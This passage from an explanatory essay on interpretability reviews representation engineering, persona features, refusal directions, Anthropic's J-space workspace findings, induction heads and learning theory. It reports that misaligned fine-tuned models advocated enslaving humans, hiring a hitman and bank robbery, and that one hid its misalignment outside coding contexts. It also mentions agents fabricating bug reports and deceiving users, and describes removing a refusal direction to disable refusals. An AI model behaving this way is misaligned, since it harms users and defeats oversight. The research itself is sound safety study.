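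This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the field only collects labels for neurons. But if any stable pattern can count as a component, the top-down approach is mechanistic too, and its successes wouldn't show that small parts explain anything. Kästner and Crook argue, more usefully, that decomposability comes in degrees, and that researchers can find out how far a network can be taken apart only by seriously trying.

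Potts is optimistic because neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists haven't given up. Researchers can repeat and control experiments on neural networks far better than biologists can in their own work. However, Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their processor, and they still learned little about how it worked from the standard methods of neuroscience.

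Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption behind this optimism the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define. In its weak form, humans can understand most of what is important. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, which matter to the computation but can't be translated into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and they call on others to prove or refute it.

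Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore right that the field rests on an assumption. But they need a version of it too, since a pattern across ten thousand neurons is of limited use as an explanation if it corresponds to a concept alien to humans. The weak form of the assumption may also be too weak to guarantee safety, because understanding "most" of a model could leave out much of what it learned late in training, as the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues suggested.

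### What a claim of emergence has to show

People often call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly in larger models or when nobody trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues think neither is enough. They ask for a small set of higher-level variables that predict the behaviour and screen off the details. In other words, once someone knows the values of these variables, knowing the weights and activations as well shouldn't improve the prediction:

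P(behaviour | summary, details) = P(behaviour | summary)

Anyone who knows the number of molecules in an ideal gas, its volume and its temperature can calculate its pressure, and learning the speed of each molecule adds nothing. If an honesty score for a language model worked the same way, two runs with the same score but different activations would be equally likely to end in a lie. If knowing which attention heads were active still improves the prediction, the score is incomplete.

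Because training adjusts every part of a language model, Krakauer and colleagues think anyone who claims emergence in one must also study its parts and describe the local mechanisms that produce the higher-level variables.

One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves. They describe an extreme case in which a model absorbs every detail of its environment and never forms a simpler internal picture. Neither a top-down nor a bottom-up explanation would work for such a model.

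### Irrelevant, insufficient or inefficient

Researchers have changed language models' answers in predictable ways by altering particular parts, as Anthropic's researchers did with the features for Texas. The gas laws, similarly, follow from facts about molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that detailed inspection of a complex system can be unnecessary or even misleading, which suggests that the parts are irrelevant, but these examples don't support that conclusion.

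A list of the parts isn't enough to explain a behaviour. Knowing which 26 attention heads help GPT-2 small choose a name explains very little without knowing what information they pass to one another. But those connections are also facts about the parts, and circuit researchers already study them. A stronger claim is that some behaviours have no manageable explanation in terms of parts, however researchers choose them. That may be true of writing a persuasive essay, but complexity alone doesn't establish it.

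The most defensible version of this claim is that the parts are often an inefficient place to start. Starting with them works well for finding out how a model closes a string in Python, at least in a sparse model. But a researcher who wants to know why a model flatters its users would hardly know which of its billions of weights to examine first. A system-level summary that predicts flattery would be a much better starting point, if someone can find one. The researcher might still have to work out which components produce the flattery to know when the summary will stop being reliable.

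## Which behaviours have been explained by patterns across the whole network?

To look for a summary that predicts flattery, researchers can prompt a model to flatter, prompt it again not to, and compare the activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built a research programme on such comparisons in *Representation Engineering*. Hendrycks, a member of the team, later argued alongside Hiscott for working from the top down.

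The programme borrows from a debate in neuroscience about whether thinking is the work of particular neurons and their connections or consists of patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. On the second view, researchers can study these patterns without first tracing the connections. Zou and colleagues wanted to apply this view to neural networks.

### A direction from contrasting prompts

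Their method for finding a direction for honesty has four steps:

1. Take a set of true statements, and instruct the model to be honest in some runs and dishonest in others.
2. Record the activations at a chosen layer while the model processes its response.
3. Find the direction that best separates the two sets of activations.
4. Use this direction to read new runs or to steer them.

The simplest way to do step 3 is to take a difference of means. If *x* is the vector of activations, then

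*v* = (average *x* in the honest runs) − (average *x* in the dishonest runs)

To read a new run, multiply *x* by *v*, number by number, and add up the results. A high score suggests honesty. To steer, add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model runs:

new *x* = *x* + α*v*

A positive α pushes towards honesty and a negative one towards dishonesty. The direction can also be removed:

new *x* = *x* − (*x* · *v* / *v* · *v*) *v*

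Suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (4, 1) in the honest runs and (1, 2) in the dishonest ones. Then *v* is (3, −1). A new run with activations (1, 1) scores 3 − 1 = 2. Steering this run with α = 0.5 changes its activations to (2.5, 0.5), which score 7. Removing the direction from the original activations instead gives (0.4, 1.2), which score 0.

Zou and colleagues mostly used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which paired activations differ most. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. Using the honesty direction they found, they could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the model had been instructed to be honest, on examples they hadn't used to find the direction.

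Adding the fixed honesty direction to the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 35.9% to 42.4%. A method that needs more computation raised it to 54.0%, but it calculated a new vector for each question by running it with both a truthful and an untruthful instruction. So most of that larger gain didn't come from a single direction that represents honesty in general.

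A direction that predicts a concept well may also be of little use for steering the model. Zou and colleagues found this when they looked for a direction for utility (roughly, how pleasant a situation is). Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, found the direction that best predicted which of two situations was better, but strengthening or suppressing it barely changed what the model wrote. Another method found a direction that worked well for both prediction and steering, but removing it hardly reduced the model's accuracy, so it was evidently not necessary. The difference of means did best across the three tests of prediction, steering and removal.

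A direction that passes these tests may still not track exactly what its name suggests. The team's immorality indicator also activated on the words "use the gun" in a harmless answer, which they took as a sign that it might not reliably track intent.

### From insecure code to bad advice about everything

Unlike honesty, which researchers chose to look for, emergent misalignment surprised them, and it is hard to see where in a network to start looking for its cause. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the effect, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

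The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

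In controls run by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code didn't make the model misaligned. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The flawed code was identical in both cases, so it can't be the whole cause. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the training examples imply. A model that hasn't been trained as an assistant can become misaligned in the same way, so the effect doesn't require that training.

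Betley and colleagues call the behaviour emergent because it is unexpected and appears only in sufficiently capable models. They don't claim weak emergence, so the behaviour may still have a manageable description in terms of the network's parts.

### Ten features out of 2.1 million

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a description in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice about cars and then asked for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

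The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and found the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each feature, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding one of the ten to the original model made it misaligned, while subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

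The strongest feature normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

This suggests a simple explanation. A model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the fine-tuning data. But the character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model starts to do so too. The explanation also fits the controls, since a teacher who supplies flawed code on request needn't be malicious.

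Apart from the steering experiments, the study found that the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated its misaligned models from its aligned ones. The feature also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though these models still showed no misalignment on the test questions. Reinforcement learning produced the same broad misalignment, although it supplies only a score for each answer and no text to imitate. The OpenAI researchers think this is because the misaligned character was already available in the model. Fine-tuning on a little over a hundred examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, and a similar number of good answers about health worked almost as well.

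In 2025, researchers at Anthropic started instead from a trait, such as malice, and used contrasting instructions to find its direction, which they called a "persona vector", much as Zou and colleagues did for honesty. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) says this line of research shows that interpretable persona features help to cause the effect. It also cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which the broad change in character was easier for the model to learn than the narrow task alone.

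The finding has held up in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and for the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

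But a model's character after fine-tuning can vary between conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful and harmless examples. The model looked aligned on the standard questions whatever the mixture, but it gave misaligned answers when the prompt set up a coding context, and more of them the more insecure code it had trained on. A summary of the model's character could therefore miss the problem completely if researchers checked it only on standard questions.

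### One direction for refusal, or several

Chat models refuse many kinds of harmful request, from weapons to fraud, and training can affect all these refusals together. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in a range of open chat models. They found it by taking the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

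This is about as compact as an explanation of a broad behaviour could be. It is also a striking success for the difference of means, since the method uses no information about how the network computes the direction.

In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that one direction was too simple. They searched for directions by how well they controlled refusal, and found several that worked, along with whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions in which none has a negative weight:

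*v* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃, with every *a* at least 0

If any direction in the cone can control refusal, the difference of means had found one good direction among many. The first result is still correct that this direction controls refusal, but that doesn't imply that refusal consists of this direction alone. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that two directions at right angles can still influence each other's effects, because later layers are nonlinear. Counting perpendicular directions is therefore not a reliable way to count separate mechanisms.

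A cone with a few basic directions still has far fewer dimensions than a residual stream, which has thousands. The later finding therefore still allows a short description of refusal, but one that requires more than a single number.

### A workspace made of words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a pattern in how a model uses information in general, rather than in a specific tendency such as refusal or misalignment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) takes the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, but a small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it and the person can report it. The researchers looked for something that plays the same functional role in Claude, and took no position on whether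 Claude has experiences.

They started with information that the model could put into words. Suppose someone slightly changes one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. This will change the final layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones. A table of these effects, for every number in the earlier vector and every number in the later one, is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts to obtain a matrix *J* for each layer, and then calculated a direction for each word *w* in the vocabulary:

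*v*_w = *J*ᵀ*u*_w

Here *u*_w is the vector that the unembedding uses to score the word. Adding *v*_w at the middle layer makes the word more likely, on average, at some point from there on. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to output "spider" from effects specific to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

At any position, about 25 of these word directions are active above chance. The space of such small combinations, called the J-space, accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Its contents become meaningful about a third of the way through the network, and just before the end the next word of output replaces them.

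For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, similar swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

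Since the word directions come from effects on the output, they would be expected to affect it. To test whether the same information would work equally well outside the J-space, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

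| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| the word directions | 60% |
| the part inside the J-space | 61% |
| the remainder | 28% |
| the remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance but most of its effect. The last row is the strongest evidence, because it shows that even the part outside the J-space acted mostly by changing the J-space later in the run.

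A workspace should also make the same information available for different purposes. The researchers used the same swap to replace "France" with "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for numbers, perhaps because the model doesn't represent small numbers along these word directions.

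The workspace account also predicts that some tasks shouldn't need the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, the model normally named Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. After a swap from Spanish to French in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage after the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was equally visible through the lens in both tasks, so its presence there didn't show whether the model was using it.

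The researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but with the strongest version of this ablation, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less if it could write out its working, which fits the idea that it otherwise holds intermediate results in the J-space.

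This is probably the best case so far for a pattern-level explanation of something as general as reasoning. It summarises a huge number of activations in a few words, and it predicts which tasks will fail as well as which will succeed. But the researchers admit that they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary new task will need the J-space. The lens also covers only concepts with one-token names and doesn't show how they relate to one another, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has connected them into a thought about how many legs a spider has.

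### Why both sides can claim these results

The misaligned models gave bad answers about marriage, money and politics. Models refuse requests that have little in common except that they are harmful. Many tasks use the J-space. None of these behaviours seems to come from a single component, and researchers found ways to control them without tracing the connections between neurons. Supporters of pattern-level explanation can reasonably count these results as successes.

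The same experiments can also be read as support for explaining networks by their parts. Researchers controlled each behaviour by changing one or a few directions and leaving the rest of the network alone. If a direction counts as a unit, this is causal localisation. The "toxic persona" was one of 2.1 million features, and the OpenAI researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, the main tool for breaking activations into parts. They say this helped them make more progress, and make it faster, than simpler methods from representation engineering.

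Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting in which emergent misalignment still appears, and reduced the fine-tuning to a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. This strengthens the case for explaining behaviour by parts, because a behaviour that shows up in answers on all kinds of subjects can apparently have a cause about as local as the edits ROME makes to change a fact.

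The global workspace also relies partly on a small set of attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers whose weights were best suited to copying the word directions from one position to another. In one experiment, they added a concept to the activations while the model read a prompt, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model normally named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% when those heads were switched off. Switching off random sets of heads of the same size didn't reduce the rate.

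So the two descriptions are compatible in these cases, since a direction controls an effect that involves the whole network. Many later heads and MLP blocks read the same residual stream, so changing one widely used quantity there affects many outputs at once.

The two sides can still disagree about whether a few such quantities are enough. The OpenAI results suggest that one isn't. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal actions but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did. Training on different subjects also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none of these matched the effect of any single feature. A single score for how misaligned the model is would hide these differences. The J-space is a more extreme case. Only a few words are active at once, but the vocabulary has more word directions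 than the residual stream has dimensions, so the full set of possible contents isn't low-dimensional.

### States the model never enters by itself

Like setting activations to zero, steering can put a model into a state that ordinary text never produces. In the example with two activations, honest runs average a score of 11 and dishonest runs average 1. Steering the activations (1, 1) with α = 0.5 gives a score of 7, which is between the two averages. With α = 5, the activations become (16, −4) and the score is 52, far above both. If the model then behaves oddly, that is weak evidence about how it behaves without steering.

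OpenAI's limit of 10% incoherent answers excludes the worst cases, but a steered model could still write coherent answers from an unusual combination of activations. It would help if researchers routinely reported how far their steering pushed each direction beyond its range on ordinary prompts. This would still miss some unusual states, because two activations can each have a normal value but never have those values together on ordinary prompts.

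The objection is weaker against some of these experiments than others. The persona features became more active in the fine-tuned models before anyone steered them, so the models evidently enter roughly that kind of state without steering. Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model also makes it behave more like the original, which is easier to interpret than making a normal model behave strangely. The J-space swaps exchange two amounts already present in the run, though at every position and across many layers, which no ordinary prompt would do. Doubling the strength to get more swaps to work made the results harder to interpret.

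### Control without explanation

People can control something without knowing how it works. Turning a radio's volume knob reliably changes how loud the music is, but it doesn't explain how the radio receives a station. Similarly, a direction could control a behaviour without explaining how the network produces it. Wang and Veitch got good results from trained edits at randomly chosen heads, which shows how easily this can happen.

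The best defence is to use the direction to predict something that steering alone wouldn't reveal. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a training experiment. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, training it to talk about honesty when someone asks should change how it behaves when nobody asks. They took unfinished tasks, added a question inviting Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it to answer with thoughts about ethical principles. Then they tested it without the question, on reports about software bugs that an AI agent had fabricated.

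The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score went back up to 0.22. Removing them from the untrained model made no difference. In a second test, about assistants with secret instructions to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 and rose only to 0.23 after a similar removal. This result is less clear because the removal also made the untrained model worse. Still, the workspace account predicted a change in behaviour that the training hadn't directly rewarded, and the researchers could trace much of that change to the directions the account identified.

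Important parts of the explanation are still missing. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a piece of information to enter the J-space. The OpenAI researchers say they have a limited understanding of how the persona features produce particular behaviours, and that a deeper study, perhaps of circuits, may be needed. In both cases, the direction explains its downstream effects much better than it explains why it became active.

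Finding a direction also does not explain how it came to exist. Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the origin of the persona features by searching a million web documents, from an open collection of training text, for those most closely connected with them. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This fits the idea that the models learned these characters from ordinary writing. A stronger test would be to train a model without such stories and see whether the features, and the misalignment, still appear.

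## Can the course of training explain what a trained model does?

A persona feature in a finished model must have formed during training for some reason. Some researchers hope to explain models by tracing this history. They look for regularities in how networks change as they train on more text or get larger. Most of what they measure, such as the average loss, is a property of the whole network, but the best-studied case involves pairs of attention heads.

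### "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs Potter"

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, the circuit makes B more likely. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached another "Mrs":

1. At every position, a head in an early layer copies in information about the previous token. The position of "D", the first fragment of "Dursley", therefore carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
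2. At the new "Mrs", a head in a later layer attends to positions that came after "Mrs". This is the induction head. It finds "D" and raises its score.

The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Implementing the rule normally takes two heads in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't do it.

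The circuit performs a simple form of in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in general by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (natural-log units). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the right token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability at the later position.

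Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models showed none of these changes. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models past this change were better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. The circuit explains both the improvement and the new mistake.

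So a property of the whole network and a few identifiable parts changed together. This doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn to combine heads across layers around this time, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so the match in timing is weaker evidence for those models.

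### From small models to larger ones

To go beyond timing, the researchers changed the architecture. An attention head scores each position using a vector there, called a key, and they let each head mix in the key from one position before:

new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, one head can do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual, as the researchers had predicted.

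Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from trained models. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning disappeared, which is strong causal evidence. In small models with MLP blocks, they consider the evidence strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium that the heads account for most of it. They had no ablations for their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

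*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) fills part of this gap. Ablating the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic prediction task. A model with three billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This shows that induction heads matter in larger models, but a synthetic task can't show how much of the in-context learning on ordinary text comes from them.

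The timing depends on the data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads emerge more slowly when contexts are longer. A theory of training should explain why, and ideally predict when such a circuit will form.

### The shape of the low ground

Every possible setting of a network's weights has a loss. For a network with two weights, these losses could be drawn as a landscape, with the loss as height, and training would be a walk downhill. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies the shape of the low ground around the point training reaches.

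This ground is often degenerate, meaning that the weights can change in some direction without changing the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of a network with two weights, *u* and *v*, and the loss (*u* + *v*)². Raising *u* by 1 and lowering *v* by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, because the data constrain only the sum of the weights.

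The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Take all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and let *V*(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ

for some constant *c*. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor, which drops out in the cases below.) A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the ground is more degenerate.

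| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | Area when ε falls 100-fold | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | a disc | 100 times smaller | 1 |
| *u*⁴ + *v*² | a long oval | about 32 times smaller | 3/4 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | a strip | 10 times smaller | 1/2 |

Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds a half to λ, and a direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing. In the middle row, the loss rises more slowly than quadratically along *u*, so this direction adds only a quarter.

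The theory uses λ to explain why learning might happen in jumps. In Bayesian inference, which weighs up all possible settings at once, the favoured region of the landscape after *n* examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + λ × log *n*

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a more complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. The lower score is better, so the simple solution is preferred after 1,000 examples (569 to 697) and the complicated one after 100,000 (49,345 to 50,115). The preference switches at about 20,000 examples, and the switch can be abrupt even though neither solution has changed. But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the loss landscape, and nobody has worked out in general how far the Bayesian result applies to it.

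### Five stages in a small model

Nobody can measure the volume *V*(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers estimate λ by letting the weights wander at random from their trained values, with a pull towards low loss and another back towards the start:

estimate of λ = *n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

Here β controls the strength of the pull towards low loss. The more free directions there are, the more easily the walk stays at low loss, and the lower the estimate.

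Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate while they trained a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They divided the training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for what had changed in each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
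| 0–900 | the model learned to predict each token from the one before |
| 900–6,500 | it began to use word order and learned common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | heads that copy information about the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| after 17,000 | the researchers found no significant change |

Other training runs gave similar stages. The method is attractive because it needs no prior knowledge of the circuit, unlike the measures that Nanda and colleagues used to follow grokking in modular addition. But it shows only that something changed, and researchers still have to find out what. It can also miss the beginnings of a change. The future induction heads had started to exchange information with earlier heads in the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions.

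Hoogland and colleagues say they have not yet established a causal link between degeneracy and these developments. They also found that λ sometimes fell, as in the third stage, which suggests the network was becoming simpler. Existing theories of how networks develop don't account for this.

### Does the geometry point to the right parts?

Ji and colleagues tested whether the same kind of geometry agrees with a circuit of 26 components that they had found by intervention, using ablation and patching. They used Pythia-1B, an open model with 144 heads and MLP blocks and 154 saved training checkpoints. The task was to choose the correct closing bracket in nested sequences such as "( [ ] )".

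At each checkpoint, they measured how steeply the loss rises on average when each component's weights move slightly, and how much ablating that component changes the predictions. Changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. This seems to be good evidence that geometry can reveal when a mechanism forms.

However, most of the agreement came from a model-wide trend. When the researchers replaced each component's own ablation effect with the typical effect across all components, the correlation with its geometry was still 0.50. The steepness measure is therefore much better at showing when the model is changing than which component is responsible. Another geometric measure was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growth of the circuit's components.

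Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard way of estimating λ in a model of this size. The random walk moved the weights by several times their magnitude and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained model. They kept their own samples within a region where the predictions hardly changed. At the final checkpoint, the resulting estimates ranked components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

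### Nudging the data

A physicist can learn about the inside of a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the response. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to neural networks. They ask how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of something, such as code or one particular token in one context, and they call this response a susceptibility.

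They don't have to retrain the model to estimate it. Roughly, they make many small random changes to the weights of one attention head and record two things each time, the loss on all text and the loss on the chosen token. Then

susceptibility = −covariance(overall loss, token loss − overall loss)

Suppose three changes to a head raise the overall loss by 1, 2 and 3 units, and raise the loss on "urs" after "D" by 2, 4 and 6. The covariance is 0.67, so the susceptibility is −0.67. The changes harm this prediction more than they harm predictions overall, which suggests that the head helps to make it. If the same changes had lowered the loss on the token by 1, 2 and 3, the susceptibility would be +1.33, which suggests that the head normally works against the prediction.

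Baker and colleagues calculated this for the 16 heads of a three-million-parameter model and a large sample of tokens, then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The first pattern was much the same for every head and was related to where words begin and end. The second separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four models they trained from different starting points.

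The method found a known circuit without anyone having to ablate heads or guess what they do. But the second pattern accounts for less than 2% of the variation among first-layer heads and less than 0.4% among second-layer heads. Someone who didn't already know about induction heads might not have noticed its importance. The results also depend on the quality of the random sampling, which Baker and colleagues regard as the main limitation.

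Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the approach to Pythia-14M and grouped tokens by the responses they produce. They found 510 interpretable clusters, covering patterns in grammar, code and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders. They take this overlap as a sign that both methods recover similar structure. The agreement between two such different methods is encouraging, but sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even in random networks, so it would help to repeat the comparison on an untrained model.

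A better test is to use susceptibilities to change what a network learns, as in an experiment reported in *Patterning* (2026). Giving more or less weight to the training data that stand out in the second pattern made the induction circuit form earlier or later. In a separate task, balancing parentheses, the researchers used local learning coefficients to steer training towards one of two algorithms. Both interventions on training had predicted effects inside the network, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves. So far, the experiments involve small models and simple mechanisms.

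### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

Sudden changes can occur during training and, apparently, as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the improvement.

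Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. The model's expected score is *p*¹⁰ under exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The table shows six imaginary models in order of size.

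| Tokens right | Whole answers right | Expected score out of 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 21 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 70 |
| 98% | 81.7% | 163 |

The first column rises steadily, but someone who saw only the last column would think the first two models couldn't do the task at all and that the ability arrived with the last three. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent cases of sudden ability in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or a similarly strict rule for multiple choice. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, its improvement with size looked much smoother.

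This explains many jumps, but not all. Olsson and colleagues measured the sudden rise in in-context learning in nats, which already give partial credit, though the rise happened during training and not between models of different sizes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss on training text instead of their size. On some tasks, the models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring.

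Sudden abilities are therefore not always an illusion, but a jump in a test score doesn't necessarily mean there was a jump inside the model, so each case needs checking with a smoother score. Strict scoring is still reasonable when only a complete answer is useful, as with a telephone number or a program that has to run. Even a jump that also appears with a smoother score isn't by itself evidence of weak emergence.

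### A physics of learning

Average loss is far more predictable than scores on particular tests. Within a family of models, it follows a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. If the exponent for computation were −0.05, every tenfold increase in computation would lower the loss by 11%. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, treat such laws as early pieces of a theory they call learning mechanics. The theory would also draw on simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, the behaviour of infinitely large networks, rules for choosing training settings, and similarities between networks trained in different ways.

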